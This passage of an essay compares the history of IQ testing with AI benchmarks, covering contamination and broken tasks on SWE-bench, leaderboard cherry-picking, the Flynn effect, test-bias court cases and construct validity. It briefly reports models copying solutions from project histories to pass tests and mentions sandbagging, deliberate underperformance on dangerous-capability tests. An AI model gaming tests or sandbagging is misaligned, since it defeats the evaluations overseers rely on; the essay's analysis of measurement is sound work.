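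If the cause is deep, a high index is a good sign that a model will do well on tasks no benchmark covers, but if it is contingent, the index mainly shows how well the company has covered the tasks it chose to work on. Epoch AI expects that companies could keep improving their models broadly in either case, though they would have to pay for each gain separately if the cause is contingent.

### Four skills in place of one

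A single scale fits worse when it includes people as well as models. Most people solve nearly all the visual puzzles in ARC-AGI, a benchmark of abstract patterns, but do no better than guessing on graduate-level science questions. The reverse is true of many models. The index formula cannot fit both sets of results, because under it a person or model with higher capability should do better on every benchmark.

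In 2026 researchers extended the Epoch index to deal with this. They gave each model and each group of people four skills instead of one capability. Leaving aside an adjustment for lucky guesses, the formula becomes

score = σ(a₁s₁ + a₂s₂ + a₃s₃ + a₄s₄ − D)

Each s is the test-taker's level in one skill, and each a is how much that skill counts on the benchmark. A science benchmark can depend mostly on one skill and a visual puzzle on another. Strength in one skill can still make up for weakness in another, which is not true of human tests according to process overlap theory. The researchers also tried a version without this compensation, but the calculation did not converge.

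They named the skills after looking at which benchmarks depended on each one most. By their estimates, these were the results at the end of August 2026:

| Skill | Typical benchmarks | Leading models compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | Visual and abstract puzzles | Probably above average people but below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Graduate science questions, advanced mathematics | Above every group of people |
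| Agentic capabilities | Long software and office tasks | About level with skilled generalists |
| Older question answering | School science and reading questions | Unknown, because nobody has run the main tests on current models |

The table is more useful than saying that the best models score about 162. But the names of the skills can be misleading, as can the names of factors in human intelligence testing. The second skill may reflect wide recall more than scientific ability, since even human experts do poorly on some of those tests outside their narrow field.

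The four-skill version was much better than a one-skill version at predicting scores that the researchers had held back, which is good evidence that one dimension misses something. The evidence for these particular four skills is weaker. Only 6% of the possible scores existed, about six for the average test-taker. Repeated calculations at first produced different sets of skills. To get one answer, the researchers had to assume that experts are at least as good as generalists at every skill, and that new releases usually improve on older ones from the same family. Even then, four of the ten final runs placed the groups of people differently, mainly on agentic tasks.

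The ADeLe Team chooses 18 skills in advance, including reasoning, attention and knowledge of various sciences, so the skills do not depend on which models are in the sample. The team uses a scale for each skill to rate how much of it a question demands, then checks how often a model succeeds at each level of demand. It used the resulting profiles to predict which questions 15 models would solve in tasks it had not used to build the predictions. Given one question that a model solved and one that it failed, the method rated the solved one as the more likely success between 73% and 85% of the time, depending on the model. The most advanced of the 15 was OpenAI's o1, which is now two years old, and the team has called for new versions of the scales suited to more capable systems.

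## How scores can rise without an equal rise in ability

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best models' pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of programming tasks, rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Models did get better at programming in that time, but a pass rate can also rise because developers trained a model for one kind of task, because answers leaked into its training data, or because a company published only its best result. IQ scores can rise for similar reasons, and psychologists have measured several of these effects.

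### Practice and coaching

People usually score higher on an IQ test the second time they take it. A student of Binet's saw five children gain nearly half a year of mental age in two weeks. *Response Time Reduction Due to Retesting in Mental Speed Tests* reports that four meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, put the gain from the first test to the second at 0.23 to 0.42 standard deviations. That is about 3.5 to 6 IQ points, enough to lift a child from 68 to above a cutoff of 70. But *Retest effects in cognitive ability tests* (Scharfen, Peters and Holling, 2018), which combined 122 studies with 153,185 participants, found no further increase after the third test.

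Lessons aimed at a test have effects of a similar size. Hao, Baird and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Test Preparation on Performance of Large-Scale Educational Tests*, pooled 28 studies and found an average gain of 0.26 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from 0.10 to 0.42. They also cite these results from two meta-analyses published in 1984:

| Preparation | Average gain in standard deviations |
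|---|---|
| Practice on the identical test | 0.42 |
| Practice on a different version of the test | 0.23 |
| Coaching for the SAT, an American college admission test | 0.15 |
| Coaching for other aptitude and intelligence tests | 0.43 |

A higher score after coaching may reflect a real gain in ability, since a student who learns algebra for an exam knows more algebra afterwards. But some coaching only teaches tricks, such as eliminating wrong answers before guessing. In a study of the College English Test that Hao and colleagues describe, drilling for the test raised scores by 0.27 standard deviations, while working on general language skills did not raise them. The study was not an experiment, so other differences between the students may explain part of this, but the test is a weaker measure of English if drilling raises scores more than learning English does.

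Researchers can check whether a gain is broad by testing people on tasks they did not practise. *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity* cites a meta-analysis of 87 studies that tested people this way after training their working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. They improved by about 0.8 standard deviations on the trained task or very similar ones, and by about 0.3 on other tests of working memory. On tests of reading comprehension, arithmetic, and verbal and nonverbal ability, the average gain was below 0.1. The training was fairly short, so these results don't rule out that years of good teaching could raise general ability.

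An AI model normally learns nothing from taking a benchmark, because running the model does not change its parameters. Coaching happens when developers train the next version on the kinds of task the last one failed. If that training teaches programming in general, the new version will also do better on tasks outside the benchmark.

### Familiar tasks and better conditions

Some memory tests ask people to watch a series of letters and say whether each letter matches the one three places earlier. Many people are confused at first and improve once they understand what to do. *Retest effects in working memory capacity tests* (Scharfen, Jansen and Holling, 2018) notes that such familiarity can make a later score more valid than the first, because anxiety and confusion no longer hold people back. It also cites a study that suggests the opposite, in which second scores on ability tests depended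 less on g and more on memory.

The way an AI model is tested can also lower its score. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes a February 2026 upgrade to the software that models use to read files and run commands. Epoch AI also changed the limits on how much text a model could process. When it retested important models, their scores improved significantly, although the models had not changed. The old scores had understated what the models could do. Anyone who compared an older model's score from before the upgrade with a newer model's score from after it would have mistaken part of the difference for progress. Epoch AI now shows only results from the new set-up by default.

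Spending can also change the conditions of a test. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, by Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, cites an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get a high score on ARC-AGI. The problem resembles the one Lippmann saw in the time limits on the army tests. A score reached at such expense shows what a model can do when money hardly matters, which is useful to a researcher but less so to a company choosing a model for routine work.

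### Leaked answers and SWE-bench Verified

Judging by practice gains, people score about three IQ points higher on a test if they have already seen the same questions than if they have seen a different version. A language model can gain much more from a leaked question, because it may have memorized the answer word for word.

This was one reason OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, for a time the standard benchmark for AI programming. Each task comes from a real problem reported in one of twelve open-source Python projects. The model is given the report and the code from before the repair, and has to write its own repair. Hidden automatic tests then check whether the repair works and whether it has broken anything else. OpenAI released this version in August 2024, keeping 500 of the 1,699 tasks that software engineers had reviewed from an earlier benchmark.

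OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, published on 23 February 2026, explained why the company would no longer report results on that benchmark. The tasks come from public software projects, so both the reported problems and their repairs can end up in training data. To look for leaks, OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three other models about every task, with up to fifteen attempts to draw out details. All three could reproduce parts of some tasks or their solutions. GPT-5.2 wrote out an exact repair when given a short piece of the description, Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash produced details of a task when given only its identification number.

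OpenAI also found that models were more likely to solve tasks that had appeared in their training data. It did not estimate how many points this added to any model's score. The evidence is enough to distrust a small lead on the benchmark, but it does not show that leaked tasks caused most of the rise in scores since 2024.

### Tests that fail correct answers

The other problem made scores too low. OpenAI examined 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. In one, the hidden tests require a function called "get_annotation", a name that does not appear in the description, so a correct repair that uses a different name fails. In another, the original programmers had fixed three faults at once, and the tests check all three, but the description mentions only one.

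The flaws affect about 82 of the 500 tasks. A model that solved all the others and none of these would score about 84%. The best published score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so it was already close to that practical limit. But models solved some of the flawed tasks, perhaps partly because of leaks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one case its written reasoning included a detail from the project's later release notes. So a model could be marked wrong for correct work and still get credit for answers it had memorized.

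OpenAI chose tasks that o3 often failed, so its audit was good at finding tests that were too strict. It was not designed to find tests lenient enough to pass a faulty repair, since o3 would usually have passed those.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, where it had found fewer and milder leaks, but withdrew that advice in July 2026. An automated review that included a final human judgment classed 200 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks as broken, and a separate review by engineers classed 249 that way. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes an independent audit that found 15–24% of all the tasks unsolvable.

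The engineers thought 9.4% of the tasks were broken mainly because their tests were too lenient. That leaves about 25% with other faults, such as overly strict tests or vague or misleading descriptions. A model that failed all of these and passed everything else would score about 75%, but the best models reached 80.3%. They must therefore have passed some tasks that a competent programmer could easily have failed, by guessing what the tests required or by knowing the answer. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. When Epoch AI runs SWE-bench Verified, it deletes each project's later history and blocks network access to prevent this.

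People can also lower a score on purpose. Binet warned that some parents might teach a child to feign weakness, and Eriksson and colleagues cite evidence that developers can program a model to underperform on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. A company has little reason to do this on a public ranking, but it might if a high score on a test of dangerous abilities would delay a release.

### Saturation and the replacement of benchmarks

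A benchmark is saturated when the leading models score so close to its maximum that it no longer distinguishes between them. If some tasks are flawed, this can happen at scores well below 100%, as on SWE-bench Verified. Progress then seems to slow even if the models are improving as fast as before. Terman's 1916 scale had the same fault for able adults, since it could not distinguish between two people who passed every item.

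Developers then move to a harder benchmark. According to Quanta Magazine, new ones now get "created and solved with clockwork regularity". OpenAI preferred SWE-bench Verified as a test of programming for about eighteen months, then recommended SWE-Bench Pro for less than five months. Replacing tests this often removes many leaked questions and gives the best models room to improve, but it makes progress harder to follow. Epoch AI built its Capabilities Index to solve this problem.

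### Publishing the best of several results

Suppose a parent pays for three IQ tests and shows the school only the highest score. If chance error is typically 4.7 points, as in Dickson's data, choosing the highest score would add about four points on average, even if the child learned nothing from practice. With ten tests, it would add about seven.

AI companies had a similar opportunity on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where users compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method, converts the votes into ratings. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that Chatbot Arena let a few companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the one they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most in the period studied. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. On the Arena's scale,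 users would prefer a model with a 100-point lead about 64% of the time.

Some of that gain may not be luck. If the ratings follow a normal curve, the best of ten versions is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. An advantage of 100 points therefore implies a standard deviation of about 65 points between versions, and some of that variation could come from real differences in quality. A company that releases the best of ten versions may well give its customers a better model. But *The Leaderboard Illusion* also tested versions on the real leaderboard and found that submitting several could help even when they were identical, which can only be luck. Counting only votes cast after the version was chosen would give a fair rating.

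### Rising IQs across generations

IQ scores have also risen over generations, far more than practice on a particular test could explain. The political scientist James Flynn noticed this in studies where people who took both an old test and a newer one usually scored higher on the old one, because its norms came from an earlier generation that had scored lower. In 1984 he reported that Americans had gained about 14 points between 1932 and 1978. Three years later he found gains of 5 to 25 points in a single generation across fourteen countries.

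According to *The secular trend of intelligence test scores*, two later meta-analyses found an average rise of about three points a decade, though scores have recently fallen in several countries. *Wait, Where’s the Flynn Effect on the WAIS-5?* gives the same rate for the United States and mentions gains of seven or eight points a decade elsewhere.

This "Flynn effect" matters in schools because test norms go out of date. At three points a decade, a test with twenty-year-old norms gives scores about six points too high. On a normal curve, about 0.8% of children would then score below a cutoff of 70, compared with 2.3% on up-to-date norms. If a school switched to a new edition with up-to-date norms, nearly three times as many children would fall below the cutoff, even though their ability was the same.

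If IQ scores rose between generations only because general ability (g) rose, they should have risen most on the subtests that depend most on g. *Are intelligence tests measurement invariant over time?* (Wicherts, Dolan and colleagues, 2004) examined five sets of data, including Dutch adults tested between 1967 and 1999 and Dutch children tested between 1982 and 1993. Abilities shared across the subtests could not account for all the gains. On some subtests, people from different generations with the same underlying ability had different expected scores, so the tests lacked measurement invariance. The change in IQ is therefore not a reliable measure of the change in general ability, though general ability may still have risen.

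*To g or Not to g?* found a similar mismatch among 1,187 American children tested between 1957 and 1999. Scores rose less on the verbal subtests than their g loadings predicted, and more than predicted on the "performance" subtests, such as puzzles. Which type of subtest showed the larger gain overall depended on whether the researchers compared generations of children or versions of the test.

Dutch conscripts' IQ scores rose about 20 points in thirty years, enough to raise the share of people scoring above 130 on the old norms from about 2% to about 25%. Flynn thought that so many brilliant people should have produced a cultural renaissance, and he saw no sign of one. He concluded that the tests measured something only weakly linked to intelligence. This conclusion may be too strong, since better schooling and nutrition could have improved real abilities without producing more geniuses.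 But he was right to look for achievements outside the tests.

### What AI systems have achieved outside the tests

On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the P ≠ NP conjecture. The problem had been open since the late 1970s. Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that both proofs come with versions for Lean, a program that checks every step. The models can't have remembered a proof, because nobody had written one, and an argument that was merely plausible would not pass Lean's check.

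A company could still publish its successes and hide its failures. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI tried an unreleased model on about 4,000 mathematical problems, mostly with a single prompt, and published solutions or progress on 372 of them, or about 9%. That would be a poor score on a school examination but is extraordinary for research problems. A list of solved problems alone does not give a success rate, because it omits the number attempted.

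An improved benchmark score sometimes came before the wider achievement. In 2012 a neural network beat other programs by a wide margin on ImageNet, an image-classification benchmark. Quanta Magazine credits this result with starting the "deep learning revolution", the shift towards the kind of system behind today's language models. Hardt studies the flaws of benchmarks, but he also calls them "the mistake that made machine learning". The difference in scores was large enough for even a flawed benchmark to show researchers which method to pursue.

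People who distrusted rising scores could also be badly wrong about what came next. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd compared eighteen months of forecasts with events. He had expected models to reach 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and they reached 94% by September. That alone could mean only that people had misjudged how fast companies would master one test. But superforecasters, people with unusually good records at prediction, also underestimated revenue, and customers don't keep paying for models that score well only because the test answers leaked. The superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and by Todd's count the companies reached $100 billion by July.

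These achievements are strong evidence that AI abilities have risen a great deal. They do not show that every benchmark measured the rise accurately, or that a model able to prove a new theorem has improved as much at office work.

### How to tell the causes apart

To find out how much of a rise is real, testers need new tasks of known difficulty that nobody has prepared the model for. Comparable difficulty matters because a model would also score higher on a new set that happened to be easier. Testers can check this by giving both sets to skilled people. Suppose a group of engineers finds the old and new tasks equally hard, and two models get these invented results:

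| | Old tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | 50% | 45% |
| Newer model | 80% | 60% |

The newer model leads by 30 points on the old tasks but 15 on the new ones, so about half of the lead carries over. If it also led by 30 points on the new tasks, preparation for the old test would be a poor explanation of the rise. With 200 new tasks, chance could shift the 15-point lead by about ten points either way, so "half" is a rough estimate.

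*Automatic- and Transformer-Based Automatic Item Generation* reports that people gain almost as much on a retest when the new questions differ only on the surface as when they are identical, so rewording a question is not enough to make it a new task. But *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* cites studies in which paraphrasing a question, or changing the names in an arithmetic problem, drastically shifted models' scores. A drop after the names are changed suggests that a model relied on the original wording, but a steady score does not prove that it could solve a different kind of problem.

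It is also hard to say when a model is unprepared for a test. Training it on a wide range of mathematics is education, and training it on near copies of the test is coaching, but much of what developers do lies in between. OpenAI now favours tasks that experts write privately, with reviewers judging each answer as a whole, as in its GDPval benchmark of professional work. This reduces leaks and the harm from badly written automatic tests, but it costs more.

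Open mathematical problems have no answers to leak, and Lean can check the proofs, but it is much harder to establish how difficult the problems are. Good mathematicians have tried and failed to solve some of them for decades, while others may still be open because hardly anyone has tried.

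## Whether a test measures the same thing in different test-takers

Testing a model on new tasks that nobody has prepared for can show how much of its lead carries over, but not what the tasks measure. That is hardest to establish when test-takers differ from the people the test was designed for, as when a child speaks another language at home or a language model takes an exam written for people.

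### How the idea of validity changed

Early testers usually checked a test against a criterion, an outcome that mattered in its own right. Terman, for example, compared IQs with progress through school. In 1946 the American psychologist J. P. Guilford wrote that a test is valid for anything with which it correlates. That standard is good enough for a school that only wants to predict next year's marks, but it helps little in judging whether a test measures intelligence, because no agreed outcome shows how intelligent a child is.

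Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed a way round this in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955). A researcher first sets out a theory of the construct, then works out how scores should behave if the test measures it, and checks each prediction. Scores on a test of anxiety, for example, should rise before an operation, fall after successful treatment and agree with scores on other anxiety tests. Cronbach and Meehl called this set of linked predictions a nomological network. In 1959 Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske added that a test should correlate less with tests of other constructs than with tests of the same one. If an anxiety test correlates as closely with a vocabulary test as with other anxiety tests, it may mainly measure reading.

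Samuel Messick argued in 1989 that researchers validate the conclusions people draw from scores and the actions they take, not the test itself. Michael Kane later turned this into a practical method, which is to list every step from the answers to the decision and look for evidence for each one. A school that put a child in one of Berkeley's atypical classes had to assume four things:

- The examiner had marked the answers correctly.
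- The child would do about as well on other questions of the same kind.
- A low score meant trouble with ordinary lessons.
- The child would learn more in the special class.

Dickson had reasonable evidence for the second and third steps and almost none for the fourth. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) notes that several professional testing bodies now endorse this broad view of validity.

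Denny Borsboom, Gideon Mellenbergh and Jaap van Heerden argued in *The Concept of Validity* (2004) that a test is valid for measuring an attribute only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. A mercury thermometer meets this standard because heat makes the mercury expand, and it remains valid even if a doctor makes a bad decision based on the reading. Intelligence tests may not meet the standard. If g, or general intelligence, is only a summary of separate abilities, it does not cause the scores, however well they predict school marks.

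Borsboom's definition seems better to me for deciding what a score means. But a school that has to justify a placement also needs Kane's steps, because a test could meet Borsboom's standard perfectly and the special class could still be bad.

### Two pupils with the same ability

Suppose Ana and Ben are equally good at arithmetic. Each solves 80% of problems read aloud in their home language. The school then gives them similar problems in written English, which Ben speaks at home and Ana is still learning. Ben's expected score is still 80%. Ana misunderstands a quarter of the problems and gets those wrong, so her expected score is 60%. The test lacks measurement invariance because pupils of equal ability have different expected scores.

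Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, use a simple formula for the link between ability and score:

score = α + λ × ability + chance error

Here α is the starting level and λ is how steeply scores rise with ability. If ability means the percentage a pupil solves in the home language, α is 0 for both children, but λ is 1 for Ben and 0.75 for Ana. The loss therefore grows with ability. A pupil in Ana's position who could solve 40% loses 10 points, while Ana loses 20. If unfamiliar English lowered every such pupil's score by the same number of points, α would differ between the children instead of λ. The strict definition of invariance requires the whole distribution of scores, not only the average, to be the same for people of equal ability in every group.

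As with Dickson's pupils who spoke little English, retesting Ana next week would not reveal the problem. Checking whether the score predicts her marks might not reveal it either, because 60% could be an accurate forecast if next year's lessons are also in English. The score would still be a bad reason to put her in a class for slow learners, since she needs to learn English.

Researchers can't observe ability directly, so they look in the answers for signs that a test measures different things in different groups. One method is to compare pupils from two groups who have the same total score and check whether an item is harder for one group. This finds items that are out of line with the rest, but it can miss a handicap that affects every item equally, because the handicap also lowers the total scores used for matching. A more direct check is to test the same children in both languages.

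### Diana, Larry P. and PASE

Lawyers used that check in *Diana v. State Board of Education* (1970), a case about nine Mexican-American pupils from Spanish-speaking homes in California. Their schools had tested them in English and placed them in classes for the "educable mentally retarded". When a bilingual examiner let them use either language, their scores rose by about 15 points on average, and most scored above the cutoff for those classes. Practice alone usually adds 3.5 to 6 points, so language probably explains most of the gain. The state settled the case and agreed to test children in their home language and to retest those already in the classes.

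The next California case concerned black children, most of whom spoke English at home, so translating the test could not settle it. In *Larry P. v. Riles* (1979), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the state had used racially and culturally biased tests to place black children in these classes. Black pupils scored about 15 points below white pupils on average. Judge Robert Peckham noted that Wechsler had based the original norms of his children's test on white children only. The publishers later added black children to the sample but barely changed the items.

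Peckham had little evidence about individual items, because the publishers had never systematically compared how black and white children answered them. One item asked what to do if a much smaller child starts a fight. The approved answer was not to hit back, and black six- and seven-year-olds failed it more than twice as often as white children of the same age. In a study of 4,000 children, the gap between black and white children was about 12 points on vocabulary but only 2 on a number-coding task. That pattern is consistent with a language handicap, but also with real differences in how many words the children had learned.

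The state's best argument was that bias might not matter, because if schools and employers demand the skills in the test, a low score still predicts difficulty, whatever its cause. Peckham answered that an employer may turn away someone likely to do the job badly, but a school has a duty to teach. He added that placement in these classes made the tests' predictions come true, so the children's later marks could not validate the tests. He kept a ban on using IQ tests to put black children in the classes. According to the California Department of Education, an appeals court later upheld part of the ruling and reversed part.

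Less than nine months later, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois reached the opposite result on largely the same tests in *Parents in Action on Special Ed. (PASE) v. Hannon* (1980). Judge John Grady distrusted the experts on both sides and went through the questions himself. He found eight suspect items on two versions of Wechsler's children's test and one on the Stanford-Binet. They included the fight question and "What does a stomach do?" One witness said many black children answered that a stomach growls. Grady thought so few items would hardly ever change a placement.

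He also stressed that Chicago's schools did not rely on the score alone. In a sample of pupils examined by school psychologists, 56% of those who scored 65–69 went to a special class, compared with 32% of those who scored 75–79. The two girls named in the case had learning disabilities that the first examiners had missed. A psychologist who retested them recognised the disabilities partly because their scores varied so much between subtests, which a single IQ score does not show.

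| | *Larry P.* | *PASE* |
|---|---|---|
| Black share of all pupils | 10% | 62% |
| Black share of pupils in the special classes | About 25% | 82% |
| Who had to prove what | The state, that it had validated the tests for this use | The parents, that the tests were biased |
| Result | Tests barred for placing black children in these classes | Tests allowed alongside other evidence |

The third row explains much of the disagreement. Peckham asked whether the evidence justified a particular use of the scores, as Messick and Kane would. Grady mainly asked whether the items were fair and left the burden of proof with the parents.

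Neither judge had the evidence to decide whether the tests lacked measurement invariance. Reading a question is a poor way to find out how hard it is for different children. Black children also had lower averages on all 328 items of one test, and Grady thought it very unlikely that every item could be biased by accident. That would be a good argument if each item were biased separately, but a single cause, such as unfamiliar English or unease with the examiner, could lower the results on all of them. He pointed out that 15 to 20% of black test-takers scored above the white average, but many would do so even if bias lowered every black test-taker's score by several points.

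### Coard and the English special schools

In England, Bernard Coard, a Grenadian who had taught in London's special schools, made a similar complaint in *How the West Indian Child Is Made Educationally Sub-normal in the British School System* (1971). In 1967 immigrant children made up about 15% of pupils in inner London's ordinary schools but about 28% in its day schools for the "educationally subnormal", and most of the immigrant children in the special schools were West Indian. Coard blamed the language and middle-class content of the tests, the strain on children who had recently moved to a new country, and teachers who expected little of them. He argued that these low expectations helped produce the poor work that seemed to justify placing the children in special schools.

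Coard also drew on an official report in which the heads of special schools thought immigrant pupils were more likely than others to be in the wrong school. Those opinions are stronger evidence of misplacement than the percentages, because the heads had watched the children work. But the opinions can't show how much of the error came from the test and how much from the teachers who had referred the children.

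### Why unequal placement does not settle the question

In California, Black pupils were about three times as likely as other pupils to be in the special classes. In Chicago, they were nearly three times as likely as white pupils to be in them. Such figures are a good reason to investigate a test, but an unbiased test can produce them too.

Suppose one group averages 100 and another 85, both with a standard deviation of 15, and a school places every child who scores below 70 in special classes. It will place about 2% of the first group and 16% of the second. A perfectly accurate test would give these percentages if the 15-point gap reflects real differences in what the children can do, perhaps because some grew up in poverty. The percentages would be the same if the groups were equally able and the test scored everyone in the second group 15 points too low.

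Equal placement rates don't prove that a test is fair either, since bias can hide a real difference as well as create a false one. Unequal rates can also result from how a district chooses which pupils to test. In Broward County, universal screening raised the share of black and Hispanic pupils in gifted classes without a change in the required IQ, because teachers and parents had been overlooking pupils who qualified.

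Nor would an accurate test have excused a bad special class, and Peckham described California's as "educationally dead-end".

### How well IQ predicts examination results

The strongest evidence in favour of the tests is how well they predict how children do at school. In *Intelligence and Educational Achievement* (2007), Ian Deary and colleagues followed more than 70,000 English children who took a set of reasoning tests at eleven and national examinations at sixteen. The general factor from the tests correlated at 0.81 with a general factor from the examinations. It correlated less strongly with single subjects, at 0.77 for mathematics (about 59% of the variance) and 0.43 for art and design (about 18%).

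A common standard at sixteen was five or more good grades. Of the children with average test scores at eleven, 58% reached it, compared with 91% of those one standard deviation above average and 16% of those one standard deviation below, at around 85. The scores predicted results five years later very well, but about one in six of the children in the lower-scoring group still reached a standard that a school might have assumed was beyond them.

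Girls did better than boys in every subject except physics, although their general scores at age eleven were no higher. The reasoning tests therefore tended to underestimate girls' later results. The tests could still have measured girls' reasoning correctly, because the difference in results may have come from something they were not meant to measure, such as how hard the girls worked.

It is also unclear why the scores predict grades. Reasoning ability may have caused the good grades, or good homes and good primary schools may have raised both scores and grades. Many English schools use such tests to form teaching groups and set targets, so the scores could have affected some of the grades they predicted. A school also has the child's earlier marks. Expert witnesses in *Larry P.* testified that these predict later schoolwork better than IQ does. An IQ test is probably most useful when its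 result conflicts with the marks, as it did for Binet's pupil Germaine.

### What benchmark designers report

Few benchmarks have evidence comparable to Deary's. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks for language models. They selected the papers from 46,114 articles from six leading conferences, using keywords, a language model and then human reviewers. Twenty-nine experts answered a fixed set of questions about each selected paper.

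| What the paper did | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Defined what the benchmark was meant to measure | 78.2% |
| Gave any evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Reused data from earlier benchmarks or human exams | 38.2% |
| Compared models with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |

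Nearly half of the definitions (47.8%) were of concepts that researchers define in conflicting ways, such as "harmlessness". Only about 41% of all the papers therefore gave a definition that most researchers would accept. Reusing exams can cause subtler problems. The AIME, an American mathematics contest, bans calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with. A model's score on it may be a poor guide to how the model handles awkward numbers.

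The reviewers counted only what authors reported, so a paper that reported no evidence of validity may still describe a good benchmark. They also accepted fairly weak evidence, such as an author's suggestion that a design captured users' intentions better. When two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, they agreed only moderately. The review stops at 2024 and leaves out tests that companies never published at these conferences.

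In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, dropped eight with saturated or unreliable results, and applied Campbell and Fiske's idea to the rest. By that idea, two benchmarks of reasoning should rank the models more alike than a benchmark of reasoning and one of knowledge, but often they did not. Benchmarks of bias and some other safety concepts frequently disagreed even with benchmarks that had the same label.

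Scores on BBQ, a widely used bias benchmark, can reflect a model's reasoning ability as well as its bias. In one item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must say who is strong. The correct answer is that the passage doesn't tell us. A model that relies on stereotypes may choose John, but so may a model that reads carelessly. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ correlated more closely with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias benchmarks. A company could therefore raise a model's bias score by improving its reasoning, without making it less biased. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report when they release a model.

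Whether two benchmarks used the same format and scoring method was about twice as strong a predictor of how similarly they ranked models as whether they claimed to measure the same thing. But benchmarks can separate different constructs when they are designed to. Tests of over-refusal, which check whether models refuse harmless requests, ranked models in almost the opposite order to tests of whether they refuse harmful requests.

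Desai and colleagues did not remove the general factor before making these comparisons. Their results show that current benchmarks barely separate reasoning from knowledge, but they do not show that the two are the same ability. Children's vocabulary and puzzle scores also correlate, but that does not mean the two tests measure the same ability.

### Giving human tests to language models

Sühr and colleagues think researchers should stop using human tests to measure human traits in AI systems. They compare the practice to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm, which might display a number although the robot has no pulse. They argue that the link between answers and trait may not hold for a model, because test designers choose and calibrate questions by studying people. They add that the trait may not exist in a model, or may take another form.

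The evidence is strongest for personality questionnaires. These typically ask people to rate statements from 1 to 5, and scorers then reverse some of the ratings. Suppose a model gives 4 to both "I am talkative" and "I tend to be quiet". The second rating becomes 2 after reversal, so the average is 3. In one sample, human averages on the main traits ran from about 2.9 to 3.7, so the model's score would look ordinary for a person even though its answers contradict each other.

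Tests written for people can measure something different in language models. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) cites a study of three models in which a tendency to agree with everything shifted ratings by up to 1.5 points. The models' answers also did not group into the five traits that the questionnaire finds in people, although the usual measure of internal consistency was sometimes acceptable. *AIPsychoBench* (2025) reports that models often refuse to answer such questions, and that human questionnaires can't measure how a model's answers vary with the language of the test. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, 17 models took human tests of sexism, racism and morality. Their scores did not match how they behaved in practical tasks, and sometimes suggested the opposite.

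Those failures carry over only partly to tests with right answers. A correct solution to an equation is correct whoever writes it, so a high mark in a mathematics exam is good evidence that a model can do that kind of mathematics. The other conclusions people draw from a human's score are less safe to draw from a model's. A lawyer who has passed the bar exam can normally be trusted not to invent a court case, but an AI system may invent one. Sühr and colleagues mention three lawyers whom an American judge punished for citing cases that an AI system had made up. Binet's digit test would be even less informative, since a language model still has the digits in its input when it repeats them.

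Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics*, want to keep psychologists' method of building tests, though they accept that human tests can mislead. They would identify the constructs that explain how AI systems perform, write items to measure them, and then check the test on AI systems. For a medical assistant, the constructs might include clinical reasoning and communication, and one check would be whether communication scores predict patients' satisfaction. A human construct might need a new definition or might not apply at all. For example, quick thinking is associated with higher ability in people, but small models usually run faster than large ones without being more capable.

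Psychologists already have methods for studying test-takers who can't answer a questionnaire, such as babies and animals. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell suggests adapting these methods to AI. The programme also describes Clever Hans, a horse in the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic. He was actually responding to unintended movements by his questioners, and he failed when they did not know the answer. An investigator discovered this by changing the conditions of the test, and the same approach works with a language model.

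Sühr and colleagues also want new tests designed for AI, so the dispute is narrower than it first appears. I think Wang and colleagues are right that a test can be validated afresh, but they promise too much when they say that good scores on the right constructs would let us confidently predict a medical assistant's performance without testing it on specific tasks. Someone would first have to show that the scores predict performance, and keep checking as models change. It is also unclear which population of models such a test should use, since many public models are near-copies of one another and new ones soon replace them.

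### Separating capability from the benchmark score

Two recent studies try to estimate capabilities from many benchmarks at once. Ordinary factor analysis has two layers, capabilities and scores. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* adds model size as a third. Size affects capabilities, capabilities affect scores, and each score also contains error.

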